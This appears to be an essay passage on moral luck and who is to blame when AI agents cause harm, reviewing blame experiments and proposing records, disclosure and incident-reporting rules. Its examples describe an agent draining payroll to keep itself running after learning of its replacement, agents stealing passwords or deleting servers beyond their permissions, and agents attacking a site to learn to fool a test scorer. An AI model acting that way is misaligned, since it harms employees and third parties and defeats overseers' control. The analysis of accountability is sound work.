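Williams and Thomas Nagel started the modern debate about moral luck with a pair of papers in 1976. In *Moral luck*, Nagel (1976) defines it as correctly judging people for something even though a significant part of it was beyond their control. This conflicts with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* calls the Control Principle, that we can morally assess people for something only to the extent that it depends on factors under their control.

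In the standard example, two drivers forget to have their brakes checked. Both sets of brakes fail, but only one driver has a child in the way. Most people blame that driver more, although both were equally careless.

Suppose two wholesale firms deploy the same agent with the same instructions and permissions. Neither sets a payroll limit, and both plan to replace the agent next month. At the first firm, somebody mentions the plan in an email. The agent reads it and spends the payroll on servers to keep itself running, and sixty people go without their wages. At the second firm, the managers happen to discuss the plan over lunch, and the agent goes on paying bills. Neither firm had any reason to think mentioning the plan in an email would matter.

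Hartman's *In Defense of Moral Luck* describes a contradiction in how we ordinarily judge two people who act the same way when only one, by bad luck, causes harm. We think the one who causes harm is more blameworthy, but we also think that things outside a person's control can't affect how blameworthy they are. Hartman keeps the first belief and argues that luck often does affect blame.

I find the second belief more convincing here. The email would not make the first firm's decision to leave out the limit any more careless. We may be inclined to blame it more because harm is usually evidence of carelessness, but in this example we know that both firms took the same care. The first firm does owe sixty people their wages, an explanation and an apology, but that does not make it a worse firm than the second.

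Real incidents also involve this kind of luck. If the fictional company in one of Anthropic's tests had not shared its name with a real company, Anthropic would still have made its mistake about the internet connection, but the real company would not have been harmed.

If luck makes no difference to blame, many more people deserve blame. Suppose 1,000 firms run the agent without a payroll limit, and each has an independent 10% chance per year of losing the payroll, which would cost its employees $30,000. About 100 firms will cause harm in a year, but the other 900 are just as careless. A regulator could fine the unlucky firms $30,000 each, or fine all 1,000 firms $3,000 each. Both policies raise about $3 million and cost a firm the same on average, but only the second treats equally careless firms the same. However, it requires the regulator to find careless firms before anything goes wrong.

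The agent's developer has a much weaker claim to bad luck. With 1,000 such customers, the number of failures in a year will almost certainly be between 70 and 130. If the developer knows the rate, it knows roughly how much harm to expect, even though it can't predict which customers' employees will suffer.

If the two firms are equally to blame, an emergent goal doesn't add to a deployer's blame just by appearing, since it appeared at only one of them. Their blame depends on the risk they both accepted, including how much money they let the agent spend and what they could have known about its behaviour. If the second firm hears what happened at the first and still doesn't set a limit, it will be more to blame than the first firm was, even if its own agent never misbehaves.

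## How people assign blame in experiments

Juries, customers and voters will blame somebody for an AI's harm whether or not philosophers settle who deserves it. Psychologists study how people assign blame by giving them short invented stories and varying the details. Five studies by Carro and Lagnado are the experiments closest to the table of means and ends.

In every version, a hacker, usually an AI, breaks into hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. Participants from the UK and the US rated, from 0 to 100, how much each party was to blame, how much it caused the outcome and how able it was to foresee it. Each party had its own scale, so the ratings did not have to add up to 100.

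### Who chose the goal and who chose the method

In Study 1, 50 people read that a user named Henry Brown had asked an AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI had decided by itself to hack the bank. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78 and Brown's at 45. Study 2 varied how much Brown had decided.

| What Brown told the AI | Blame for Brown | Blame for the AI | Could Brown have foreseen it? |
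|---|---|---|---|
| To make money by breaking into accounts at the bank | 86.7 | 47.4 | 81.0 |
| To make money quickly | 49.7 | 73.7 | 42.3 |
| Only that he wanted funds for a political campaign | 49.4 | 73.2 | 41.3 |

The paper contains careless numerical errors. For example, Brown's figure of 86.7 appears as 87.2 in an appendix table, and the three groups total 162 people although the researchers recruited only 159. These discrepancies are too small to affect the pattern.

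Brown's blame fell by 37 points in the second version, where the AI chose the method, and stayed at that level in the third, where the AI chose the goal too. Participants seem to have cared whether he asked for the crime, but not whose goal it served. If they had simply blamed him less the further the AI strayed from his request, his blame should have fallen again in the third version, where he had asked for nothing. The second version resembles Borrowed password, where the agent steals a password to do its assigned job, and the third resembles Server transfer, where it steals one for a goal of its own.

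The last column suggests why. Participants thought Brown was equally able to foresee the hacking in the second and third versions. On that view, an emergent goal is no extra excuse because it didn't make the harm harder to foresee.

With just over 50 people in each group and widely scattered ratings, the true difference at the flat second step could be about 13 points in either direction, though that is still far less than 37. In the third version, the AI starts hacking after Brown says he needs money, so some readers may have thought it was trying to help him rather than pursuing a goal of its own. People might react differently to an agent that spends a firm's payroll to keep itself running. The first step also has a problem, because the story describes Brown as "a malicious user" only when he asks for the hacking.

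"Means" also has a narrower sense here than in the table, because Carro and Lagnado varied who chose the plan, not what the AI could reach. In all three versions, the AI hacked into accounts nobody had given it access to, so all three belong in the table's bottom row. The experiment therefore can't show whether people care if a capability was granted or acquired.

### Swapping the human and the AI

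In Study 3, the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. The table compares the results with those of Study 2.

| Instruction | Who gave it | Who hacked the bank | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack the bank | Human | AI | 87 | 47 |
| Hack the bank | AI | Human | 87 | 57 |
| Make money quickly | Human | AI | 50 | 74 |
| Make money quickly | AI | Human | 94 | 26 |

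When the instruction was vague, people put more blame on whoever chose to hack, human or AI, than on whoever gave the instruction. But they blamed a human more than an AI for the same conduct. The blame scores for choosing to hack were 94 for a human and 74 for an AI, and the scores for giving the vague instruction were 50 for a human and 26 for an AI. When one party ordered the hack and the other obeyed, the human got more blame whether they gave the order or followed it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to depart from its instructions.

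Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found something similar when nobody knew who had caused the harm. Their stories described a two-member bank team that had caused harm, for example by discriminating against loan applicants. Across four studies with 1,801 people, participants assigned the human member 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the other member was an AI than when it was a person. This held even when participants imagined themselves as that human. Participants again saw the AI as less autonomous.

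Carro and Lagnado's story, by contrast, stresses that the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously". How much blame a person gets may therefore depend on how strongly an account of the incident stresses the AI's independence, which gives a company a reason to stress it.

### Adding a developer

Study 4 added the AI's developer, who was careless in both versions. In one, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer had not tested enough to find out. The paper's main text repeats a results paragraph from Study 5 by mistake, so the figures below come from its tables.

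| | Brown asked for the hacking, and the developer ignored its tests | Brown asked for money, and the developer did too little testing |
|---|---|---|
| Blame for Brown | 87.5 | 36.4 |
| Blame for the AI | 49.2 | 68.5 |
| Blame for the developer | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| Could the developer have foreseen it? | 80.8 | 61.7 |

People blamed the two developers about equally, even though they thought the one with test results could better foresee the harm. If this attitude is stable, a developer can't protect its reputation by not looking for problems. The law is less consistent, since wilful blindness usually requires someone to suspect the truth and avoid learning it. But Brown's request also changed, and his malice may have drawn some blame away from the developer who ignored its tests. A better experiment would have kept his request the same.

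The study is also relevant to the idea that blame moves from the deployer to the developer while the total stays the same. Brown, the closest thing to a deployer in the story, got 36.4 for the vague request, compared with 49.7 in Study 2. The developer got 82.2, so most of its blame was added to the total rather than moved from Brown. Even Brown's 13-point drop may not be blame that moved, because the story in Study 2 mentioned his political campaign and this one didn't. Study 1 also left out the campaign, and his blame there was 45, a difference of about nine points that could easily be chance with groups of this size.

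Study 5 left out the developer and split the AI into a language model, which planned the hack, and an "agentic tool", which had access to the necessary resources and carried it out. When Brown had asked only for money, participants rated the tool's blame at 79, the model's at 70 and Brown's at 28. He had behaved exactly as in Study 1, so describing the software in more detail seems to have reduced his blame by 17 points. When he had asked for the hacking, they rated his blame at 93, and the split made little difference.

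The paper also reports that splitting the AI into two components made people see it as less of a cause, with a rating of 68.7 instead of 79.5. This result is uncertain because 68.7 is the rating for the language model alone. The paper describes the figure as an average of the two components' ratings, which would be 73.5.

### The advantage of a vague goal

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examines the instructions people give when cheating pays. In the first study, 597 Americans watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so honest reports earned 35 cents, while reporting a six every time earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had a simple program report for them and instructed it in one of three ways.

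| How the participant reported or gave instructions | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls in person | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number, such as "if it's a 2, report a 6" | about 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example reports to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar figures. Köbis and colleagues explain that people who write a rule have to spell out the lie, while those who turn a dial can ask for profit without telling the machine to lie.

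The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have looked honest about 14% of the time. But the main result held when the researchers compared the numbers people reported instead of sorting them into honest and dishonest.

The effect also depended on the interface. In another study, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, as users of today's agents do. By their own account, about a quarter of these instructions asked for cheating, roughly the same share as with written rules. People could also have been vague when using their own words, so the dial may have encouraged cheating partly by offering profit as an official setting.

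Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that a deployer can gain by not specifying the method. Suppose the sales director wants a rival's price list. If she tells the agent to guess a password, she has to admit to herself what she is doing, and people will blame her heavily if it comes out. If she asks only for the list by Thursday, the agent may still steal a password to get it, but Brown's ratings suggest she would get only a little over half as much blame.

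The temptation to choose a delegate who will act selfishly or dishonestly is older than AI. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment in which people who let somebody else decide how much to donate tended to choose whoever would donate least. Köbis and colleagues found that when people chose agents based on their past reports, they preferred dishonest ones, whether human or machine. A deployer could similarly choose a model because it is known for taking shortcuts.

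Human helpers provide some protection against cheating because they often refuse to do it. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people obeyed only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, obeyed about 60% to 95%. Those models are now old, so current models may behave differently.

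No participant in these experiments judged someone who seemed to have left the method unspecified on purpose. Brown's request looked innocent, and people might blame a director much more if she had also switched off the reports on how her agent worked. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret an instruction.

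### Blaming the AI itself

People blame an AI more when it seems to have a mind. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants read about an AI that unfairly favoured high-status people when allocating COVID-19 vaccines. Some also read that the AI was a tall man of 30 called Tay who liked hiking, owned a dog and loved *Star Wars*. Across this story and one about censored news, such details raised blame for the AI from 2.4 to 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. Blame for the company also rose slightly, though that rise could be due to chance.

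The result was different when participants had to divide 100% of the responsibility. In a story about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old, the humanlike version raised the AI's share from 5.8% to 10.2% and lowered the company's from 29.5% to 23.2%. Because the total was fixed, any increase in the AI's share had to reduce someone else's. The evidence is also weak, because Joo counted only differences in the predicted direction, and neither change would be statistically significant on the usual two-sided test.

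A real jury can't assign fault to an AI, so it has to place the blame elsewhere. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and each divide the fault in two invented cases. One case is much like Overdue bills, where the agent does its assigned job within its permissions. A restaurant owner gives an AI the password to a server he shares with a neighbour's shop and asks it to fix his slow website. To free up space, the AI deletes old data without asking, and most of it belongs to the neighbour.

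Across all the cases, 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault at least once. The researchers then told them that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 divisions that had blamed the AI, part of its share went to the user or the victim instead of the company behind it. Often the participant had increased everyone else's share in proportion, but in 26 divisions the user or the victim got more than a proportional increase. One participant had given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Without the AI, the victim got 25% and the user 45%, while the company's share fell to 30%, so blaming the AI had helped the company.

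### Varying what the AI was allowed to do

None of these experiments varied an AI's permissions while keeping everything else the same. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* comes closest. In it, 300 people read about a legal decision in which the AI had a small, moderate or large role. On a scale from 1 to 7, the human's average responsibility rating fell from 5.56 to 4.44 to 3.87 as the AI's role grew, while the AI's rose from 1.99 to 3.22 to 4.76. Unlike Brown's blame, the human's responsibility fell at each step. But the descriptions also changed how much authority the human had, so it is unclear which change mattered.

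*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared three permission systems, but measured what the agents did, not whom people blamed. When users set rules in advance for what to allow, more actions outside the assigned task got through than under either of the other two systems. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners cared whether an action matched what they had wanted as well as whether it was allowed. This suggests that people who work with agents distinguish the power they granted from the task they set. An experiment could test whether they also make this distinction when assigning blame, by using two versions of the same story, one with a stolen password and one with a password the firm had handed over.

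### Whether people's judgments show whom we ought to blame

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's mail server at someone else's request. It asks whether the blame belongs to the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the framework developers who gave the agent unrestricted access to the machine, or the company that trained the model. An experiment could show which answer most people would give, but that answer might be wrong.

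Knowing whom people blame helps to predict what juries will do, and Carro and Lagnado point out that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense. It can also help to test claims about what everyone thinks. Carro and Lagnado say their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because people still held humans responsible when an AI had acted autonomously. But the philosophers who defend the gap ask whether anybody deserves blame, not whether people will blame somebody. Danaher expected people to look for a culprit even when nobody deserved punishment. Both developers in Study 4 were careless, so the study doesn't show how people would judge a careful one.

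Some differences in these ratings are poor evidence about who deserves blame, because they come from details that shouldn't matter. Few people would defend their judgment if they learned that they had blamed an AI more because it owned a dog, or blamed Brown less because the story named two parts of the software. But they could readily defend blaming Brown more when he asked for the crime.

The equal blame in the second and third versions of Brown's story is harder to assess. It seems to depend on the belief that he could foresee an AI's shortcut and an AI's own goal equally well, a factual claim that participants had no way to check. If published tests showed that agents often take illegal shortcuts but almost never pursue goals of their own, Brown would have a better excuse in the third version than participants gave him.

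## What developers and deployers should document

Many disputes about blame depend on which powers people gave the agent before the harm, which dangers they knew about, and who accepted those dangers. These facts are hard to establish afterwards. PocketOS's founder and Railway publicly disagreed about whether a narrower token had been available, and nobody outside Amazon can tell which permissions Kiro used when it deleted a live system. The EU's code of practice for the most advanced AI models gives a reason to keep records in advance. According to its recitals, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, information about an incident is often scattered, and some may be gone by the time the company learns that anything went wrong.

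### Powers, rewards and intended behaviour

Sharkey and colleagues trace harm back through its causes. An AI system's effects come from its behaviour, which depends on its affordances, its capabilities and its propensities (what it tends to do out of everything it could do). These depend on earlier decisions about training, security and deployment. In Overdue bills, the wage payments failed because the agent had made 24 payments. The firm had made this possible by giving the agent payment authority without a weekly limit, and the manager's instruction and the developer's training led the agent to use that authority as it did. Different people made these decisions, so an investigator needs a record of each.

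Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit before anybody expands a system's affordances. This includes adding tools, releasing the system more widely and loosening a guardrail, such as a rule that the agent must ask a person before it spends money. The model may be unchanged, but earlier tests no longer show what the system can do. For example, a firm that tested its agent with access only to a mailbox learned little about an agent that can also pay bills.

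To explain why an agent used its powers as it did, investigators need to know what training rewarded as well as which affordances the agent had. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes that developers write this down and keep updating it. The six sections of a Reward Report cover basic details, the purpose of the optimization, the people and institutions it affects, the technical implementation, the tests, and plans for maintenance. The developer explains what the reward measures and why, lists known cases of reward hacking in the same field, and describes how the system avoids them. Later versions add any unexpected behaviour and what the developer changed in response. The paper's main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and meant to improve using feedback from the public. One question for its developers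 was which outputs would make them take it offline.

A Reward Report would help an investigator tell specification gaming from goal misgeneralization, because the test is whether the bad behaviour would have scored highly in training. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a companion policy paper, adds that successive reports would give regulators such as the FTC a paper trail. But developers can record only what they know they rewarded. OpenAI's training unintentionally rewarded agents that had broken out of their limits. A report written before training would have described the intended reward, so only an update based on the training records would have revealed the problem.

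Some developers also publish a behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how they want a model to act. Outsiders can use it to tell a design choice from a defect. Suppose the invoice agent holds back a payment it suspects is fraudulent, and an honest supplier goes bankrupt waiting for the money. If the specification requires the model to hold back suspicious payments, the developer has to defend that policy. If it requires the model to leave such decisions to a person, the agent malfunctioned.

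A specification can also be evidence against the developer who wrote it. In Server bills, the agent spends the firm's money to keep itself running. If the specification had a rule against this, it would show that the developer didn't want the behaviour, but also that the developer had thought of the danger and could have tested for it.

### What a useful record contains

A record for a particular agent should cover seven things:

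1. The tools, permissions and credentials that somebody granted, with a reason for each. The *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* tells developers and operators to grant an AI system only the permissions it needs to function, and to assess the risks. Without written reasons, nobody can check whether they did.
2. Everything else the agent can reach, including stray credentials, shared files and people it can write to. For PocketOS, this would have meant finding the token in the unrelated file and checking what it could do.
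3. The limits that people assume are in force and the limits that somebody has tested, with the date of each test. Anthropic's test environment had an internet connection that nobody knew about, and an entry reading "no internet access, not tested" might have prompted someone to check.
4. How often the model misbehaves in tests, and under what conditions. One demonstration is enough to prove that a system can do something dangerous. Sharkey and colleagues point out that measuring how often it tends to do so takes a representative sample of situations, which is much harder.
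5. Any safeguards that somebody removed, with the reason and the name of the person who approved it. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to write this down before they make the decision, together with the containment measures they are relying on.
6. What nobody knows. Behavioural tests can't prove that a system lacks an ability, so "we saw no attempts to obtain passwords" is a more honest entry than "does not obtain passwords".
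7. Changes to any of the above, with dates. A firm that switches to a new model may need to replace most of the record.

The developer and the deployer usually have to document different things. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at HubSpot, whose customers build business agents by filling in templates. HubSpot can't anticipate every use of these agents, and its customers can't inspect how the underlying model behaves. In the invoice case, the developer would have to supply the misbehaviour rates and the firm would describe its mailbox and bank account.

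### A record for the invoice agent

Suppose the wholesale firm completed this record on 2 March, two weeks before the finance manager told the agent to clear all overdue accounts.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Granted | The company mailbox, to read bills and answer suppliers. Payments of up to $10,000 each, because most bills are smaller. |
| Also within reach | All internal email, including plans to replace software. Every employee, by email. The whole bank balance, through repeated payments. A search of the mailbox found no passwords. |
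| Limits | Ceiling of $10,000 per payment: tested on 2 March with a payment of $10,001, which the software refused. The finance director's password lifts the ceiling, and we assume that only the director has it. Weekly total: no limit. |
| Known misbehaviour | The developer reports unapproved shortcuts in 4% of test runs on office tasks. It has not tested how the model reacts to news of its own replacement. |
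| Safeguards removed | Until 1 March, a clerk approved every payment. The finance manager stopped this to save time. |
| Unknown | What the agent does when there isn't enough money for every bill. |
| Changes | None yet. |

After the wage payment fails, an investigator would compare this record with the manager's instruction and the log of the agent's actions to determine which case had occurred.

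| Case | Did a person give the means? | Did a person give the end? | What is still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdue bills | Yes, the record lists the payment authority | Yes, in the manager's instruction | Should the firm have set a weekly limit? |
| Server bills | Yes, the same authority | No, nobody asked for server time | Should the developer have found this goal in testing? Should the firm have set a weekly limit? |
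| Borrowed password | No, the password is not among the granted powers | Yes | Should the ceiling have had more protection than a password? |
| Server transfer | No | No | Did the developer or the firm have any warning of such behaviour? |

The record would probably have prevented the Wrong profile case, in which the firm wrongly believes the ceiling is in force. The test payment of $10,001 would have gone through, and the firm would have discovered the mistake two weeks early. If the firm had written "assumed" instead of running the test, the entry would show that nobody had checked.

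An investigator will be less certain about the agent's goal than about the means it used, because the log may not show why the agent bought server time. In that case, the investigator would also need the developer's training records.

Listing a power doesn't make it reasonable to grant it. The firm wrote that the agent could spend the whole bank balance and that there was no weekly limit, so it can't claim it overlooked the danger to the payroll. The record contains no good reason for accepting that danger. "Most bills are smaller" explains why the ceiling is $10,000, but not why the agent can make any number of payments.

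### What the rules require now

The EU's AI Act requires detailed records mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 11, which appears in Prighter's *High-risk AI systems*, the provider must draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. The documentation must cover foreseeable unintended outcomes as well as intended uses.

These duties don't apply yet. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants, they were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). An agent that only pays bills probably isn't on the list anyway. *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* warns against treating the postponement as a general delay, because it didn't cancel any duty already in force.

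Companies that develop general-purpose models have separate duties. They must tell businesses that build on a model what it is for and how it can interact with outside software and hardware, according to SpringLex's *Annex XII Transparency information* (2024). Developers of the most advanced models must also test and secure them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, says regulators will assume a company complies with these duties if it follows the EU's voluntary code.

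The safety chapter of that code, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025; "GPAI" means general-purpose AI), comes closest to the record described above. Before putting a model on the market, a developer sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model's training, capabilities, propensities and affordances. The report includes a behaviour specification, with the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user writes anything). The developer must also explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what could undermine that judgement.

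Developers have to update the report if the model gets new tools or if a serious incident or near miss occurs. A near miss is an incident that could have caused serious harm but didn't, so this requirement might have applied to some of what OpenAI's staff saw in May and June 2026. If a developer deliberately changes a model, it must update the report before it offers the changed version to customers. Each update comes with a list of what changed and why.

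The code applies to models and not to the systems that businesses build with them, so it doesn't require anyone to write down the wholesale firm's payment ceiling. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the duties it covers. Developers send their reports to the AI Office and publish a summary only where that is necessary for dealing with the risks, so a victim would normally have to go to court to see the rest.

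### What companies disclose

Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025. They tried to fill in 45 fields for each agent, eight of them about safety. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 safety fields, or 56%. The companies behind 25 of the agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and the researchers found no information on tests by outsiders for 23 agents.

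The gaps were largest for agents that automate business tasks, like the wholesale firm's. Their safety fields were 66% empty, compared with 44% for agents that people use through a chat window. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had information in only one.

An empty field doesn't prove that a company has no records, because Staufer and colleagues used only public information and what companies told them. They gave each company four weeks to correct its entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Even if test results exist, a business choosing an agent can't take account of them unless it can see them.

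Few developers publish system cards, which describe a system's abilities and risks, for their agents. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific cards for only four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Most other developers either published nothing or described the underlying model. A card about the model is less useful for judging blame, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. According to the AI Agent Index website, developers disclosed safety tests of the agent itself for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents. These figures are a year old, so some companies may disclose more now.

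### Finding out whose agent it was

Good records don't help victims who don't know whose agent harmed them. When Hugging Face announced the July 2026 break-in, it could describe what the agents had done but could not identify who was running them. Chocron and colleagues explain that the evidence is usually split between the victim, who sees the agent's actions, and the company hosting the model, whose logs link each session to an account. Neither can connect the actions to the account.

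One proposed method uses hosts' logs to identify the account behind an unknown agent. Suppose an agent is sending a small supplier hundreds of emails a day. An authorised body, such as the police or an email provider's abuse team, replies with a message containing a made-up reference code like RMA-7T4Q19. The agent passes the message to its model, so the code ends up in the host's logs. The authorised body then asks the likely hosts to search their logs for the few minutes around the reply, and the host that finds the code can identify the account. In tests where the agent's operator wasn't trying to hide, this worked almost every time.

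A criminal could delete unusual codes from messages before they reach the model. To prevent this, Chocron and colleagues propose putting the signal in the meaning of a message, for instance in an odd combination of topic and tone. Removing this signal also removes information the agent needs for its task.

The method doesn't work for people who run a model on their own computers, since no outside company has the logs. It also requires someone to put a message where the agent will read it, so it fails if the agent has already finished. The method identifies only an account, so tracing the supplier's emails to the wholesale firm would not show whether the firm had asked for them. An investigator would still need the firm's records.

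Agents could also identify themselves. ChatGPT Agent digitally signs each request it sends to a website, and the site can check the signature against a key that OpenAI publishes. It was the only one of the 30 agents in the index to do this. Six others used settings that make their traffic look like it came from a person's browser, according to Staufer and colleagues.

### Gaps in incident reporting

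Incident-reporting laws could give outsiders some of the missing facts, but the American ones are narrow. California, New York and Illinois each require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which they define in the same way. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubt that the attack on Hugging Face qualified. Three of the four categories require actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum. The fourth requires that a model deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

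When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was unclear whether the agents had tried to deceive OpenAI. The later finding that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the test's scorer makes the deception easier to establish. The increased risk of catastrophe is still hard to show, since the attack injured nobody. As Arnold and Llerena point out, a government might need the report to judge the risk, so it makes little sense to require reports only when the risk is already clear. Even when a report is due, these laws require little more than the date and a short summary.

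The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires companies that follow it to send a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health or property. The final report must describe the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. Those details would help show what the model was told to do and what it did without being asked.

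### The objection that records create liability

A company might reasonably worry that its records will be used against it after an accident. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, and a signed list of dangers is strong evidence of awareness. The company's lawyers could conclude that it is safer not to test for dangers, or at least not to write down the results.

Whether a firm gains by staying ignorant depends on how likely victims are to win without those records. In the earlier example, there was a 10% chance that the firm's agent was careless, and a payroll limit costing $1,200 was worth buying because the expected loss without it was $1,770. Suppose a $200 trial would show whether the agent is careless.

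| | Firm that runs the trial | Firm that doesn't look and sets no limit |
|---|---|---|
| Expected spending on precautions | $200 + (10% × $1,200) = $320 | $0 |
| Expected loss for which it is at fault | $0 | $1,770 |

A firm that runs the trial buys the limit only if it finds that its agent is careless, and it isn't negligent either way. A firm that skips the trial is negligent, but it pays only if the employees can prove it. Skipping the trial is therefore cheaper if the employees would win less than about 18% of the time ($320 divided by $1,770). Their chances could easily be that low when the only good evidence would have come from the trial. The example also leaves out criminal charges, where proof of awareness matters even more.

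One solution is to make testing compulsory, as the AI Act does for the most advanced models. Arnold and Llerena warn that such rules need minimum standards. If a company has to report only what its risk assessments reveal, and the rules don't specify how thorough those assessments must be, the company gains by assessing less.

Courts can also draw conclusions from missing evidence. The EU's new product liability rules let a court presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer won't disclose relevant evidence. US federal courts can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable, but only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. Neither rule works well when the company never ran a test. Legislators could go further by requiring a test before an agent gets access to something like a bank account, and letting courts presume that a missing test would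 have revealed the danger. This would be fair to a developer or a large deployer, but harsh on a small firm that didn't know a test was required.

Records can also help the company that keeps them. Cohen and colleagues say that a documented risk analysis can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. That depends on what the company did about the risks. OpenAI removed the filters from its hacking test to find out how dangerous its models were. That was a good reason, so a note recording it would help the company. The advice of 27 June, that there was no need to stop the run, is some of the strongest evidence against OpenAI. It hurts the company because of the decision to continue, which would have been just as careless without a written record.

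The objection is stronger when a company has recorded hundreds of minor risks. It can't remove all of them, and after an accident a jury will look mainly at the one that came true. A company can protect itself to some extent by writing down how likely it thought each risk was and why it dealt with some before others.

Lawmakers can also protect companies that report problems in good faith. The recitals in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the EU code state that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a recital in a voluntary code doesn't stop a claimant from using the facts in a report. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that governments learn about problems without punishing whoever found them. A law could also keep the report out of court while allowing victims to prove the same facts from other evidence.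 Full immunity would go too far, because a company could then report that its agents were attacking outsiders and let the attacks continue.
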